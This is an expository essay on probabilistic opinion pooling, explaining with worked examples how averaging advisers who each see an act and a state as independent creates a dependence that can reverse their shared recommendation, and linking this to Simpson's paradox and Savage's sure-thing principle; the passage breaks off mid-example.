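# Why pooling opinions that each treat an agent's choice as irrelevant can make it relevant

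## Opinions, pools and irrelevant choices

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same events into a single set. A firm might need to pool the opinions of its two advisers, Ines and Paul, when deciding whether to advertise. Its profit also depends on whether a rival withdraws from the market. Both advisers think advertising has no bearing on the rival, so each gives withdrawal the same probability whether or not the firm advertises. Ines thinks the firm is 80 per cent likely to advertise and the rival is 70 per cent likely to withdraw. Paul's figures are 20 per cent and 30 per cent.

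If the firm averages the two opinions with equal weight, the result no longer reflects Ines and Paul's shared view that advertising and withdrawal are unconnected. The average gives withdrawal a probability of 62 per cent if the firm advertises and 38 per cent if it does not. It can then favour an act that both advisers would advise against. The questions are how this happens, which pooling rules avoid it, and whether someone who has to act should treat the new connection as information or as an artefact of the method.

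### Sources, acts and states

A *source* is any person, forecast or model whose probabilities we want to combine with others. Most of the literature deals with human experts, but *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same pooling rules to parts of a neural network. An *act* is something the agent can choose, here advertising or not advertising. A *state* is a fact about the world that also affects the payoff, here whether the rival withdraws or stays.

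Two acts and two states make four combinations, called *atoms*, which are the most specific possibilities the advisers distinguish. A source's *joint opinion* consists of its probabilities for all four atoms, so it includes how likely the agent is to choose each act. Ines and Paul both treat the act and the state as independent, so their probability for each atom is the probability of its act multiplied by the probability of its state. For example, Ines's probability for advertising together with withdrawal is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

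| | Firm advertises, rival withdraws | Firm advertises, rival stays | No advertising, rival withdraws | No advertising, rival stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Paul | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Each row sums to one, and adding entries in a row gives that adviser's probability for any other event in the case. For example, Ines's probability that the rival withdraws is 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.7. Dietrich and List (2014) state in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the probabilities of the single possible worlds, their name for atoms, determine the probability of every event.

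Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected in 1991 that nobody can sensibly interpret such numbers, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz took the other side in 2002. The objection seems strongest when an agent who is still deciding assigns a probability to their own choice. It is less of a problem for an outside adviser like Ines, who can forecast her client's decision in much the same way as she forecasts the rival's. The issue matters for pooling because the advisers' disagreement about what the firm will do helps produce the new connection.

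### When a choice is irrelevant

The probability of a state *given* an act is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the act:

P(state | act) = P(state and act) ÷ P(act)

The ratio is undefined if the act has probability zero. Under Ines's opinion, the probability of withdrawal is 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7 given advertising and 0.14 ÷ 0.2 = 0.7 given no advertising. An opinion makes the choice *irrelevant* when, as here, the probability of the state is the same whichever act one assumes. The technical name is probabilistic independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) defines by an equivalent condition, that the probability of two events occurring together equals the product of their separate probabilities. Independence is symmetrical, so if learning the firm's choice would not change Ines's view of the rival, learning the rival's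 move would not change her view of the firm's choice.

Independence in this sense is relative to a person's opinion, and someone else may reasonably see a connection where Ines sees none. It also differs from causal independence, which means that neither thing influences the other. For example, a storm often follows a drop in a barometer's mercury, so anyone who notices the drop should think a storm more likely. But the drop does not cause the storm. A fall in air pressure causes both, and the barometer reading adds nothing for someone who already knows the pressure. The barometer and the storm are therefore causally independent, but probabilistically dependent for anyone who does not know the pressure.

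The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also distinguishes logical independence, which requires only that all four combinations of two propositions and their negations be possible. The firm's choice and the rival's are independent in that weak sense under every opinion in the example, pooled or not. Averaging changes their probabilistic relation. It cannot give an advertisement any new influence over a competitor, so if the pooled opinion correctly links the two choices, the link must be like the barometer's, with the firm's choice serving as a sign of something else.

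### Why anyone pools

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) starts from the fact that people disagree and sometimes need to settle on a single set of opinions. Its running example has three epidemiologists who disagree about whether the world will have eradicated polio by 2030. A policymaker may want a single summary of their views. The three may have to act as a group, perhaps by deciding how much money a government should set aside for the care of polio patients, and then they need one set of probabilities to act on. Or someone who learns of the disagreement, possibly one of the three, may want to use it to improve her own view.

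The last purpose has a long history in statistics. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* considers a decision maker who knows little about the quantity in question, consults several experts, and must combine their distributions into one before any formal analysis. The firm is in roughly this position. Dietrich and List add the case of a single person with conflicting "selves", who is inclined to think a mountain hike safe at some moments and dangerous at others, and has to decide whether to go.

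Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when speaking or acting for the group, from a consensus, which each member is supposed to adopt as a personal opinion. A board that reaches a compromise can accept a collective probability that no director holds. It is much harder to justify a consensus in which Ines comes to regard advertising as a sign of withdrawal merely because Paul, who also denies the connection, assigns different probabilities.

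One might therefore want a pooling rule to satisfy *independence preservation*, which requires that whatever all sources judge independent stays independent in the pool. Elkin and Pettigrew list it among the desirable properties of pooling rules, but warn that these properties conflict.

### The linear and the logarithmic pool

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the sources' probabilities. For sources with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and all together summing to one, the pooled probability of any event X is:

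P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

The three epidemiologists, whom Elkin and Pettigrew call Anya, Bon and Carys, give eradication probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the linear pool is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.5. The weights can also reflect competence. If Carys does not work directly on polio, the group might give her a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, which lowers the pooled probability to 0.46.

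The linear pool's probability for an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event. This is convenient because a group can settle the question of polio without asking what its members think about anything else. The result is also always coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. Majority voting does not guarantee coherence. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, recall the case of three people who vote on whether each of two claims is true and on whether both are. A majority can accept each claim separately and still reject the two together. Averaged probabilities never contradict one another in this way, so a rational person could hold the average of Ines's and Paul's opinions, however odd it looks beside theirs.

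The *logarithmic pool*, which many philosophers call the geometric pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds. It takes the weighted geometric average of the sources' probabilities for each atom x and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

Here c is whatever number makes the total come to one. For a single yes-or-no question there are two atoms, so the epidemiologists' probabilities against eradication, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, enter as well. With equal weights each exponent is one third, and the calculation has three steps:

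- The geometric average for eradication is the cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, about 0.438.
- The geometric average against eradication is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, about 0.458.
- These sum to about 0.896, so the pooled probability of eradication is 0.438 ÷ 0.896, or about 0.489.

On this question the two rules hardly differ. They differ more when a source is close to certain, and most when it gives a probability of zero. If one source with any weight gives an atom probability zero, the product is zero whatever probabilities the other sources give. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures* describes this as a veto and notes that the linear pool has no equivalent, since an outcome that one source rules out keeps some probability as long as another source with weight allows it. The veto also means that if every atom got a zero from some source with weight, all the products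 would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. In their 2014 survey, Dietrich and List therefore define the logarithmic pool only for sources that give every atom a positive probability.

The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities into atoms, whereas the linear pool does not. In another example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, Stefan reverses these, and both put the chance of no rain at 1/2. If the atoms are simply rain and no rain, the two men agree completely and the logarithmic pool gives no rain a probability of 1/2. If heavy and light rain are separate atoms, that probability rises to about 0.515. This happens because the geometric average is lower than the arithmetic average for any atom on which the sources disagree. The figures for the two kinds of rain and no rain therefore sum to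 less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of no rain. For the firm, the natural atoms are the four combinations in the table, because the payoff depends on act and state together.

### Two kinds of expected value

A pooled opinion affects what the firm does only through some way of turning probabilities into a ranking of acts. The usual way is to compute an average payoff for each act, and there are two versions of it:

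- *Unconditional expected value* weights the payoff in each state by the plain probability of that state, P(state).
- *Conditional expected value* weights the payoff in each state by the probability of that state given the act, P(state | act).

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example in which the choice between conditional and unconditional expected value matters a great deal. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she studies, the outcome is worth 1 to her if she passes and −8 if she fails. If she does not study, the values are 5 and −2, since she also has some fun. Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails, so it has the higher unconditional expected value whatever her unconditional probability of passing. But she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and only a 20 per cent chance if she does not. The conditional expected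 value of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. She should study, and the unconditional calculation gives the wrong result because it ignores the effect of studying on her chances.

The two values are equal whenever the choice is irrelevant, because P(state | act) then equals P(state). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* therefore treats the conditional formula as a generalisation of the simpler one. An adviser who thinks the firm's choice has no bearing on the rival gets the same answer from either formula.

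When an opinion does connect an act to a state, two schools disagree about which connections should count. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by conditional expected value. On this view, the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn she was going to choose, whether it causes the good outcome or only indicates it.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. If the act has no influence on the state, the theory ranks acts by unconditional expected value, weighting each state by its unconditional probability even when the choice is evidence about the state.

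Under both theories, the student should study, because studying itself raises her chance of passing. The theories differ over connections like the barometer's, which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years, largely through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. Ines and Paul each regard the firm's choice as irrelevant, so the theories don't differ when applied to either opinion alone. They can differ when applied to the average of the two opinions, because the average makes the choice a sign of what the rival will do.

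## How averaging makes the choice informative

The effect is easiest to see when the advisers are further apart. Suppose Ines now gives a probability of 0.9 to the firm advertising and the same to the rival withdrawing, while Paul gives 0.1 to each. Both advisers still regard the firm's choice as irrelevant. The last row of the table gives their equal-weight linear pool.

| | Firm advertises, rival withdraws | Firm advertises, rival stays | No advertising, rival withdraws | No advertising, rival stays |
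|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Paul | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

In the average, advertising has a probability of 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5, and so does withdrawal. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but in the table it is 0.41. The probability of withdrawal is 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82 given advertising and 0.09 ÷ 0.5 = 0.18 given no advertising. For Ines it is 0.9 in both cases, and for Paul it is 0.1.

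Ines puts most of her probability in the first column, and Paul puts most of his in the last. Averaging halves these two large entries, but they are still far bigger than the two in the middle. Under the pooled opinion, it is therefore likely that the firm and the rival will either both make their move or both do nothing, even though both advisers treat the two moves as independent.

### A formula for the new dependence

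The *covariance* of an act and a state is the probability that both occur minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero when the two are independent and positive when each makes the other more likely. In the pool above it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

Suppose there are n sources with weights w₁ to wₙ, and each treats the act and the state as independent. Source 1 gives the act probability a₁ and the state probability s₁, and so on. Write *a* and *s* for the pooled probabilities of the act and the state. By independence, the pooled probability of act and state together is w₁a₁s₁ + … + wₙaₙsₙ, and so:

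covariance = (w₁a₁s₁ + … + wₙaₙsₙ) − *a* × *s*

covariance = w₁(a₁ − *a*)(s₁ − *s*) + … + wₙ(aₙ − *a*)(sₙ − *s*)

Multiplying out the brackets in the second line gives the first. The second line is a covariance across the sources. It measures whether sources who think the act more likely than average also tend to think the state more likely than average. When the sources' opinions about the act and the state vary together in this way, the act and the state become correlated in the averaged opinion. If there are more than two acts or states, the same formula holds for each pairing of an act with a state.

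For two sources with weights w and 1 − w, the formula simplifies to:

covariance = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(s₁ − s₂)

For Ines and Paul this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, as before. The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So when two sources each treat the choice as irrelevant, it stays irrelevant in their pool only if they agree about the act, they agree about the state, or one of them has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew prove this from the same factorisation, and say it is extremely rare for linear pooling to preserve judgments of independence.

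Agreement on one of the two probabilities is enough to keep the choice irrelevant, however much the sources disagree on the other. If Ines and Paul both thought the firm 60 per cent likely to advertise, their average would still make the choice irrelevant whatever each of them thought about the rival. *Combining Evidence* (2022) describes a setting in which such agreement follows automatically. Several people share a statistical model, which fixes how probable some data would be for each value of an unknown quantity, but they start with different probabilities for those values. If one of them regards the data as no evidence about a particular value, her overall probability for the data must equal the probability the model gives the data for that value. The same is true of anyone else who regards the data as uninformative about that value, so they all agree on the probability of the data and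 the linear pool keeps the independence.

The signs of the two differences determine the direction of the new connection. Ines gives both advertising and withdrawal a higher probability than Paul does, so in the pool, advertising is evidence of withdrawal. If she thought advertising likely and withdrawal unlikely, and Paul thought the reverse, the covariance would be −0.16 and advertising would be evidence that the rival was staying.

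Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give an example with no agent in it. A coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.5, and successive tosses are independent under both hypotheses. The probability of two heads is 0.01 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, which averages to 0.13. The averaged probability of heads on a single toss is 0.3, so the probability of two heads would be 0.09 if the tosses were independent. Under the average, a head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second from 0.3 to about 0.43, because the first head is evidence that the coin is fair.

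The same paper explains this geometrically. A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. The opinions that treat two given propositions as independent do not form a convex set, an observation that Kyburg and Pittarelli credit to Richard Jeffrey. These opinions can be pictured as a curved surface. The linear pools of Ines and Paul lie on a straight line between two points on that surface, and the line leaves the surface between those points.

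Two things can be independent once a third is known, as the barometer and the storm are once the air pressure is known. Averaging can destroy this kind of independence too. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct two opinions about three yes-or-no variables, X, Y and Z. Both opinions treat X and Z as independent given Y. If Y is true, both give Z a probability of 1/2, and because they agree about Z, the average keeps X and Z independent. If Y is false, they give X probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, and Z probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. Because they disagree about both variables in this case, the average makes X and Z dependent.

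### More than two sources

With three or more sources, disagreement about both the act and the state does not guarantee a new dependence. Take three equally weighted advisers:

| | Firm advertises | Rival withdraws | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Second adviser | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Third adviser | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

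The averaged probability of both advertising and withdrawal is 0.25, the product of 0.5 and 0.5, so the choice remains irrelevant in the pool. Writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of sources shows why. Sources i and j contribute wᵢwⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ). The second adviser gives both advertising and withdrawal higher probabilities than the first does, so this pair contributes a positive amount. The second adviser thinks advertising less likely than the third does and withdrawal more likely, so this pair contributes an equal negative amount. The first and third give withdrawal the same probability, so they contribute nothing.

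Changing the weights can easily upset this balance. If the first adviser's weight rises to one half and the others fall to a quarter each, the covariance is about 0.006, and advertising becomes a slight sign in the pooled opinion that the rival will withdraw. The covariance will tend to be small in a large panel whose members' views about the act are unrelated to their views about the state, but it will be large in a panel divided into camps, where the people who expect the firm to be bold also expect the rival to give way.

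Real advisers may also think the two events are connected. The pooled covariance is then the weighted average of the sources' own covariances plus the covariance of their probabilities across sources, and the second term can outweigh the first. Suppose Ines and Paul keep their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for each event, but both think that advertising makes withdrawal five percentage points less likely. Ines puts withdrawal at 0.895 given advertising and 0.945 given none, and Paul puts it at 0.055 and 0.105. Averaging their joint probabilities with equal weights makes the probability of withdrawal about 0.81 given advertising and 0.19 given none. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each of several groups reverses when the groups are merged.

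### How assuming an act changes the weights

The formula gives the size of the dependence, but it does not make it obvious why assuming that the firm advertises should move the pooled probability of withdrawal at all, when it moves neither adviser's. The answer is that it moves the weights. The pooled probability of the state given the act is:

P(state | act) = (w₁a₁s₁ + … + wₙaₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)

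This is again a weighted average of the sources' probabilities for the state, but source 1 now has the weight w₁a₁ ÷ *a* instead of w₁. To get the new weights, we multiply each source's old weight by the probability it gave to the act, then rescale the results to sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this rule to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. It also holds when the sources treat the act as relevant, but the average then uses each source's probability for the state *given the act* instead of its plain probability.

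For Ines and Paul the calculation goes as follows:

- Before anyone assumes anything about the firm, each has a weight of 0.5.
- If the firm advertises, Ines's weight becomes (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9 and Paul's falls to 0.1. The pooled probability of withdrawal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- If the firm does not advertise, the weights are the other way round, and the pooled probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

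The averaged opinion is thus what someone would believe if they were sure that either Ines or Paul had the right probabilities and thought each equally likely to be right. For that person, advertising would be evidence that Ines is right, because she expected it, and so also evidence that the rival will withdraw, which she expects too. The firm may or may not have reason to think this way.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend this kind of re-weighting with an example about horse racing. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, and a group gives them equal weight on whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that she won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Then both read in a newspaper that she won. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so it seems natural to give him more weight on today's race, as Raiffa's formula does. The example favours the formula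 because both races involve the same horse. Ines's success in predicting her own client's decision is weaker evidence that she understands the client's competitor.

The re-weighting also makes the order of the steps matter. If Ines and Paul first learn that the firm has advertised, neither changes their mind about the rival. Averaging their opinions afterwards with the original equal weights therefore gives a probability of withdrawal of (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the firm averages first and then conditions on advertising, the probability is 0.82.

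A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if pooling opinions and then conditioning on the evidence gives the same result as conditioning first and then pooling. The term comes from the statistician Albert Madansky. His memorandum *Externally Bayesian Groups* proposes as an axiom of group rationality that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, a person who revises probabilities by conditioning on what they learn. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, Madansky proved that averaging two sources' opinions gives the same result in either order only if one source has all the weight, the two agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on how likely the event in question is given the evidence.

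When both sources treat the act as irrelevant to the state, averaging fails to be externally Bayesian exactly when it fails to preserve independence. Conditioning on the act leaves each source's probability for the state unchanged, so averaging afterwards gives the pool's unconditional probability for the state. Averaging first and then conditioning gives the same result exactly when the pool also treats the act as irrelevant.

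### How far apart the conditional probabilities can be

Covariance is not the number that a decision maker needs. What matters for the choice is how much the probability of the state differs between the acts. Dividing the pooled probability of act and state together by *a* gives *s* + covariance ÷ *a* for the probability of the state given the act. The same step for the other act gives *s* − covariance ÷ (1 − *a*). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

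P(state | act) − P(state | other act) = covariance ÷ (*a*(1 − *a*))

In the main example, the covariance is 0.16, so the gap is 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64, the difference between 0.82 and 0.18. For Ines and Paul's milder initial opinions, the covariance is 0.06 and the gap is 0.24.

The divisor is small when *a* is close to zero or one, so a small covariance can produce a large gap. Suppose Ines thinks the firm 10 per cent likely to advertise and Paul thinks it 1 per cent likely, while they still put withdrawal at 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Both expect the firm not to advertise, and the covariance is only 0.018, but the pooled probability of withdrawal is about 0.83 given advertising and 0.48 given none. The re-weighting depends on the ratio of their probabilities for the act, and Ines thought advertising ten times as likely as Paul did. If Paul had ruled out advertising, conditioning on it would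 remove him from the pool and leave Ines's 0.9.

Giving one adviser most of the weight does not help much either. If Ines has a weight of 0.9 and Paul 0.1 in the main example, the pooled probability of withdrawal is 0.82 before anyone assumes an act. It rises only to about 0.89 if the firm advertises, but drops to 0.5 if the firm does not. Paul gave not advertising nine times the probability that Ines did, which cancels her ninefold advantage in weight, so the two count equally. The largest shifts therefore tend to occur with acts that the more trusted sources did not expect, and these may be the acts on which a client wants advice.

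### Laddaga's objection and the drought case

Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation proved a theorem about pooling and independence in 1972, but philosophers came to the problem later, through a dispute over consensus. In the mid-1970s Keith Lehrer proposed that a group should settle its disagreements by weighted averaging, with weights based on the members' repeated assessments of one another's expertise. Lehrer and Wagner report in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983) that Robert Laddaga, who replied in 1977, had little objection to how the weights were chosen. He objected that averaging can make two propositions dependent in the group's probabilities even when they are independent in every member's.

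Laddaga thought this a serious defect because "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". If people treat two events as independent because of what they know about how the world works, the group has no reason to discard that knowledge just because its members disagree about how likely each event is. Lehrer and Wagner kept averaging as their method and rejected the requirement that pooling preserve independence, arguing that in many problems nobody cares which propositions happen to be independent.

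Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, supply a case in which somebody does care. An aid agency asks two experts about the risk of famine in a region. Both hold that famine results from a combination of drought and political instability, which undermines local remedies for poor crops. They also agree that drought and instability are causally and probabilistically independent, at least in the short term, but they disagree about how likely each is. The agency regards neither as the greater authority and averages their opinions. Bradley and colleagues show that the average keeps the independence only if

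(Pr₁(drought) − Pr₂(drought)) × (Pr₁(instability) − Pr₂(instability)) = 0

where Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the two experts' probabilities. This is the two-source condition again, and the case fails it by assumption.

Suppose the first expert puts the probability of drought at 0.6 and of instability at 0.5, and the second puts them at 0.2 and 0.1. Their probabilities for the dangerous combination are 0.30 and 0.02, which average to 0.16. But the agency's averaged probabilities for drought and instability are 0.4 and 0.3, and if it treated these as independent it would put the combination at 0.12. The linear pool gives a risk one third higher. Neither number is obviously wrong. The figure of 0.16 is the average of the experts' probabilities for the combination itself, while 0.12 is consistent with their agreement that the two causes are unconnected. If the agency averages the experts' views on drought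 and on instability, it cannot also average their views on the combination and keep the two causes independent.

If the drought arrives, the pooled probability of political instability rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though both experts deny that a drought is any guide to short-term politics. The first expert thought drought three times as likely as the second did, so the weights move from one half each to three quarters and one quarter. Bradley and colleagues separately object that linear pooling gives an expert the same weight on every subject, although an agency would sensibly trust climatologists more about rainfall and political scientists more about conflict. The re-weighting makes this problem worse, because an expert who forecasts the weather well gains influence over the agency's view of politics.

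## When the pool reverses the action every source recommends

Suppose the rival's withdrawal is worth 10 to the firm and advertising costs 1. The payoffs are then:

| | Rival withdraws | Rival stays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm advertises | 9 | −1 |
| No advertising | 10 | 0 |

Ines thinks the rival is 90 per cent likely to withdraw whatever the firm does, so she expects 9 without advertising and 8 with it. Paul thinks withdrawal is 10 per cent likely whatever the firm does, so he expects 1 without advertising and 0 with it. Despite their different forecasts, both advise against advertising, because it leaves the firm 1 worse off whether the rival withdraws or stays.

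Under the equal-weight average of their opinions, the probability of withdrawal is 0.82 given advertising and 0.18 given no advertising. The conditional expected value of advertising is therefore 0.82 × 10 − 1 = 7.2, and that of not advertising is 1.8. A firm that adopts the average and ranks acts by conditional expected value will advertise, against the advice of both people it consulted. In a *reversal* like this one, every source ranks one act above another, but the pooled probabilities give the opposite ranking.

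The reversal doesn't occur with unconditional expected values. The pooled probability of withdrawal is 0.5, so advertising is worth 4 and not advertising is worth 5.

| | Advertise | Don't advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 9 |
| Paul | 0 | 1 |
| Pool, conditional value | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Pool, unconditional value | 4 | 5 |

The reversal can occur even when advertising is expensive. If advertising costs c, its conditional value under the pool is 8.2 − c, which exceeds the 1.8 from not advertising as long as c is below 6.4. At a cost of 6, Ines expects advertising to cut the firm's gain from 9 to 3, and Paul expects it to turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 5. Advertising still has the higher value under the pool, 2.2 against 1.8. The limit of 6.4 is the value of withdrawal multiplied by 0.64, the gap between the two conditional probabilities. With Ines and Paul's milder initial opinions, the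 gap was 0.24, so the reversal would end at a cost of 2.4. Giving Ines nine tenths of the weight in the main example lowers the limit only to about 3.9.

### Why the pool's ranking can differ from everyone's

Conditioning on an act changes the weights of the sources, and this carries over from probabilities to values. Write vᵢ(A) for source i's conditional expected value of an act A, and aᵢ for the probability that source i gives to A. The derivation has three steps:

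- The pooled probability of A together with a state s is the sum over sources of wᵢ × aᵢ × Pᵢ(s | A).
- Multiplying this by the payoff of A in s, and adding up over all the states, gives w₁a₁v₁(A) + … + wₙaₙvₙ(A).
- Dividing by the pooled probability of A gives the pool's conditional expected value:

v(A) = (w₁a₁v₁(A) + … + wₙaₙvₙ(A)) ÷ (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)

The pool's conditional value of an act is an average of the sources' values for it, weighting each source in proportion to its pooling weight times the probability it gave the act. This average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 for advertising and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 for not advertising.

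The firm weights Ines's and Paul's opinions differently for each act, so it is mostly comparing Ines's value for advertising with Paul's value for not advertising. Ines is optimistic about the rival and Paul is pessimistic, whatever the firm does. Advertising looks good because Ines, the optimist, expected the firm to advertise.

With two sources, one can write down exactly when this happens. Let α be the first source's weight given act A and β its weight given the other act. Let m₁ and m₂ be the margins by which the two sources prefer the other act. The pool favours A if and only if

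(α − β) × (v₁(A) − v₂(A)) > β × m₁ + (1 − β) × m₂

The left side is the shift in weight between the acts, multiplied by the sources' disagreement about how well A would turn out. The right side is an average of the sources' margins. For Ines and Paul, the left side is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and the right side is the cost of advertising, which gives the limit found above. Pooling therefore reverses a recommendation most easily when the margins are small. If two advisers both think an act slightly inadvisable but disagree strongly about the client's general prospects, their pooled opinion can easily favour it.

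The direction of the disagreement also matters. If Ines expected advertising but thought withdrawal unlikely, and Paul expected withdrawal but thought advertising unlikely, the left side would be negative and there would be no reversal. The pool would instead exaggerate the advantage of not advertising. Its conditional values would be 0.8 for advertising and 8.2 for not advertising, a difference of 7.4, compared with a difference of 1 for each adviser.

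### Two conditions that rule out a reversal

A reversal cannot happen if the sources agree on the probability of each act. Then aᵢ is the same for every source and cancels from the formula, leaving v(A) = w₁v₁(A) + … + wₙvₙ(A). The same weights apply to every other act, so if each source gives act B a higher value than A, the pool does too. If Ines and Paul both thought the firm 60 per cent likely to advertise, the pool's conditional values would be 4 and 5, the same as its unconditional values. When there are more than two acts, the sources need only agree on the ratio of two acts' probabilities to rule out a reversal between those two.

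A reversal is also impossible if the lowest value any source gives the favoured act exceeds the highest value any source gives the other act. The pool's value for each act is a weighted average of the sources' values for it, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The pool's value for the favoured act is therefore higher, whatever the weights are and however much the sources disagree about what the agent will do.

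For the firm, the worst value of not advertising is Paul's 1, and the best value of advertising is Ines's 9 minus the cost. The condition therefore holds only if advertising costs more than 8. Between 6.4 and 8, the firm avoids a reversal only because of the particular probabilities in the example. If Ines were 99 per cent sure that the firm would advertise and Paul 99 per cent sure that it would not, the reversal would occur at any cost up to 7.84.

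Both conditions are easy to check before anyone acts on a pooled opinion, but the check requires the separate opinions, because the pooled probabilities alone don't show whether the sources agreed about the acts.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians have known the same arithmetic for over a century as Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with numbers that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951, on recovery among 52 patients:

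| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treated men did better than untreated men, and treated women did better than untreated women, yet the treatment seems to make no difference across all patients. The overall recovery rates with and without treatment are both averages of the men's and women's rates, but they are weighted differently because most treated patients were women and most untreated patients were men. Men also recovered more often than women, with or without treatment. With other numbers, the overall comparison can be reversed. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a higher proportion of recorded cases ended in death in Italy than in China, although the proportion was higher in China within every age group.

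In the firm's case, Ines and Paul take the place of the men and women in the medical case, advertising replaces treatment, and expected values replace recovery rates. An adviser's pooling weight corresponds to the size of a group, and the probability the adviser gives to advertising corresponds to the share of the group that receives treatment. Averaging also creates dependence between two independent events, and this has a counterpart that statisticians name after George Udny Yule. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, but the connection disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

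The two conditions that rule out a reversal also have statistical versions. The overall comparison cannot reverse if the groups have the same share of treated patients, which is one reason for assigning treatments at random. It also cannot reverse if the worst group rate under one option beats the best group rate under the other. If the ranges of the rates overlap, changing the sizes of the subgroups can always produce a reversal. Similarly, if the values being pooled overlap, some combination of weights and act probabilities would produce a reversal for the firm, though not necessarily the combination it has.

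It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The encyclopedia reports that in simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in 2009, the probability of a reversal was no more than about 3 per cent when the data were drawn at random from standard distributions. But advisers' opinions are not random draws. People who expect a firm to act boldly may well tend to expect bold action to succeed, which would make a reversal more likely.

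### Savage's sure-thing principle

The pool's recommendation also seems to violate the sure-thing principle, which many decision theorists accept. It says that someone who would prefer one act to another on learning that an event occurs, and also on learning that it does not, should prefer that act without knowing whether the event occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with a story that Pearl (2016) retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A businessman considering whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

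Suppose someone holds the averaged opinion because they are sure that either Ines or Paul is right, but don't know which. They would choose not to advertise if they learned that Ines was right, by an expected value of 9 to 8, and also if they learned that Paul was right, by 1 to 0. By the sure-thing principle they should not advertise, but the conditional expected values under the averaged opinion favour advertising.

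The mathematician Colin Blyth used Simpson's paradox to construct a counterexample to the principle in 1972. Pearl reconstructs it as a guessing game that works with any data showing a reversal. Suppose the data are 200 cards in a box, half of them red and half blue:

| | Marked cards | Unmarked cards |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 72 winners out of 90 | 9 winners out of 10 |
| Blue | 0 winners out of 10 | 9 winners out of 90 |
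| All | 72 winners out of 100 | 18 winners out of 100 |

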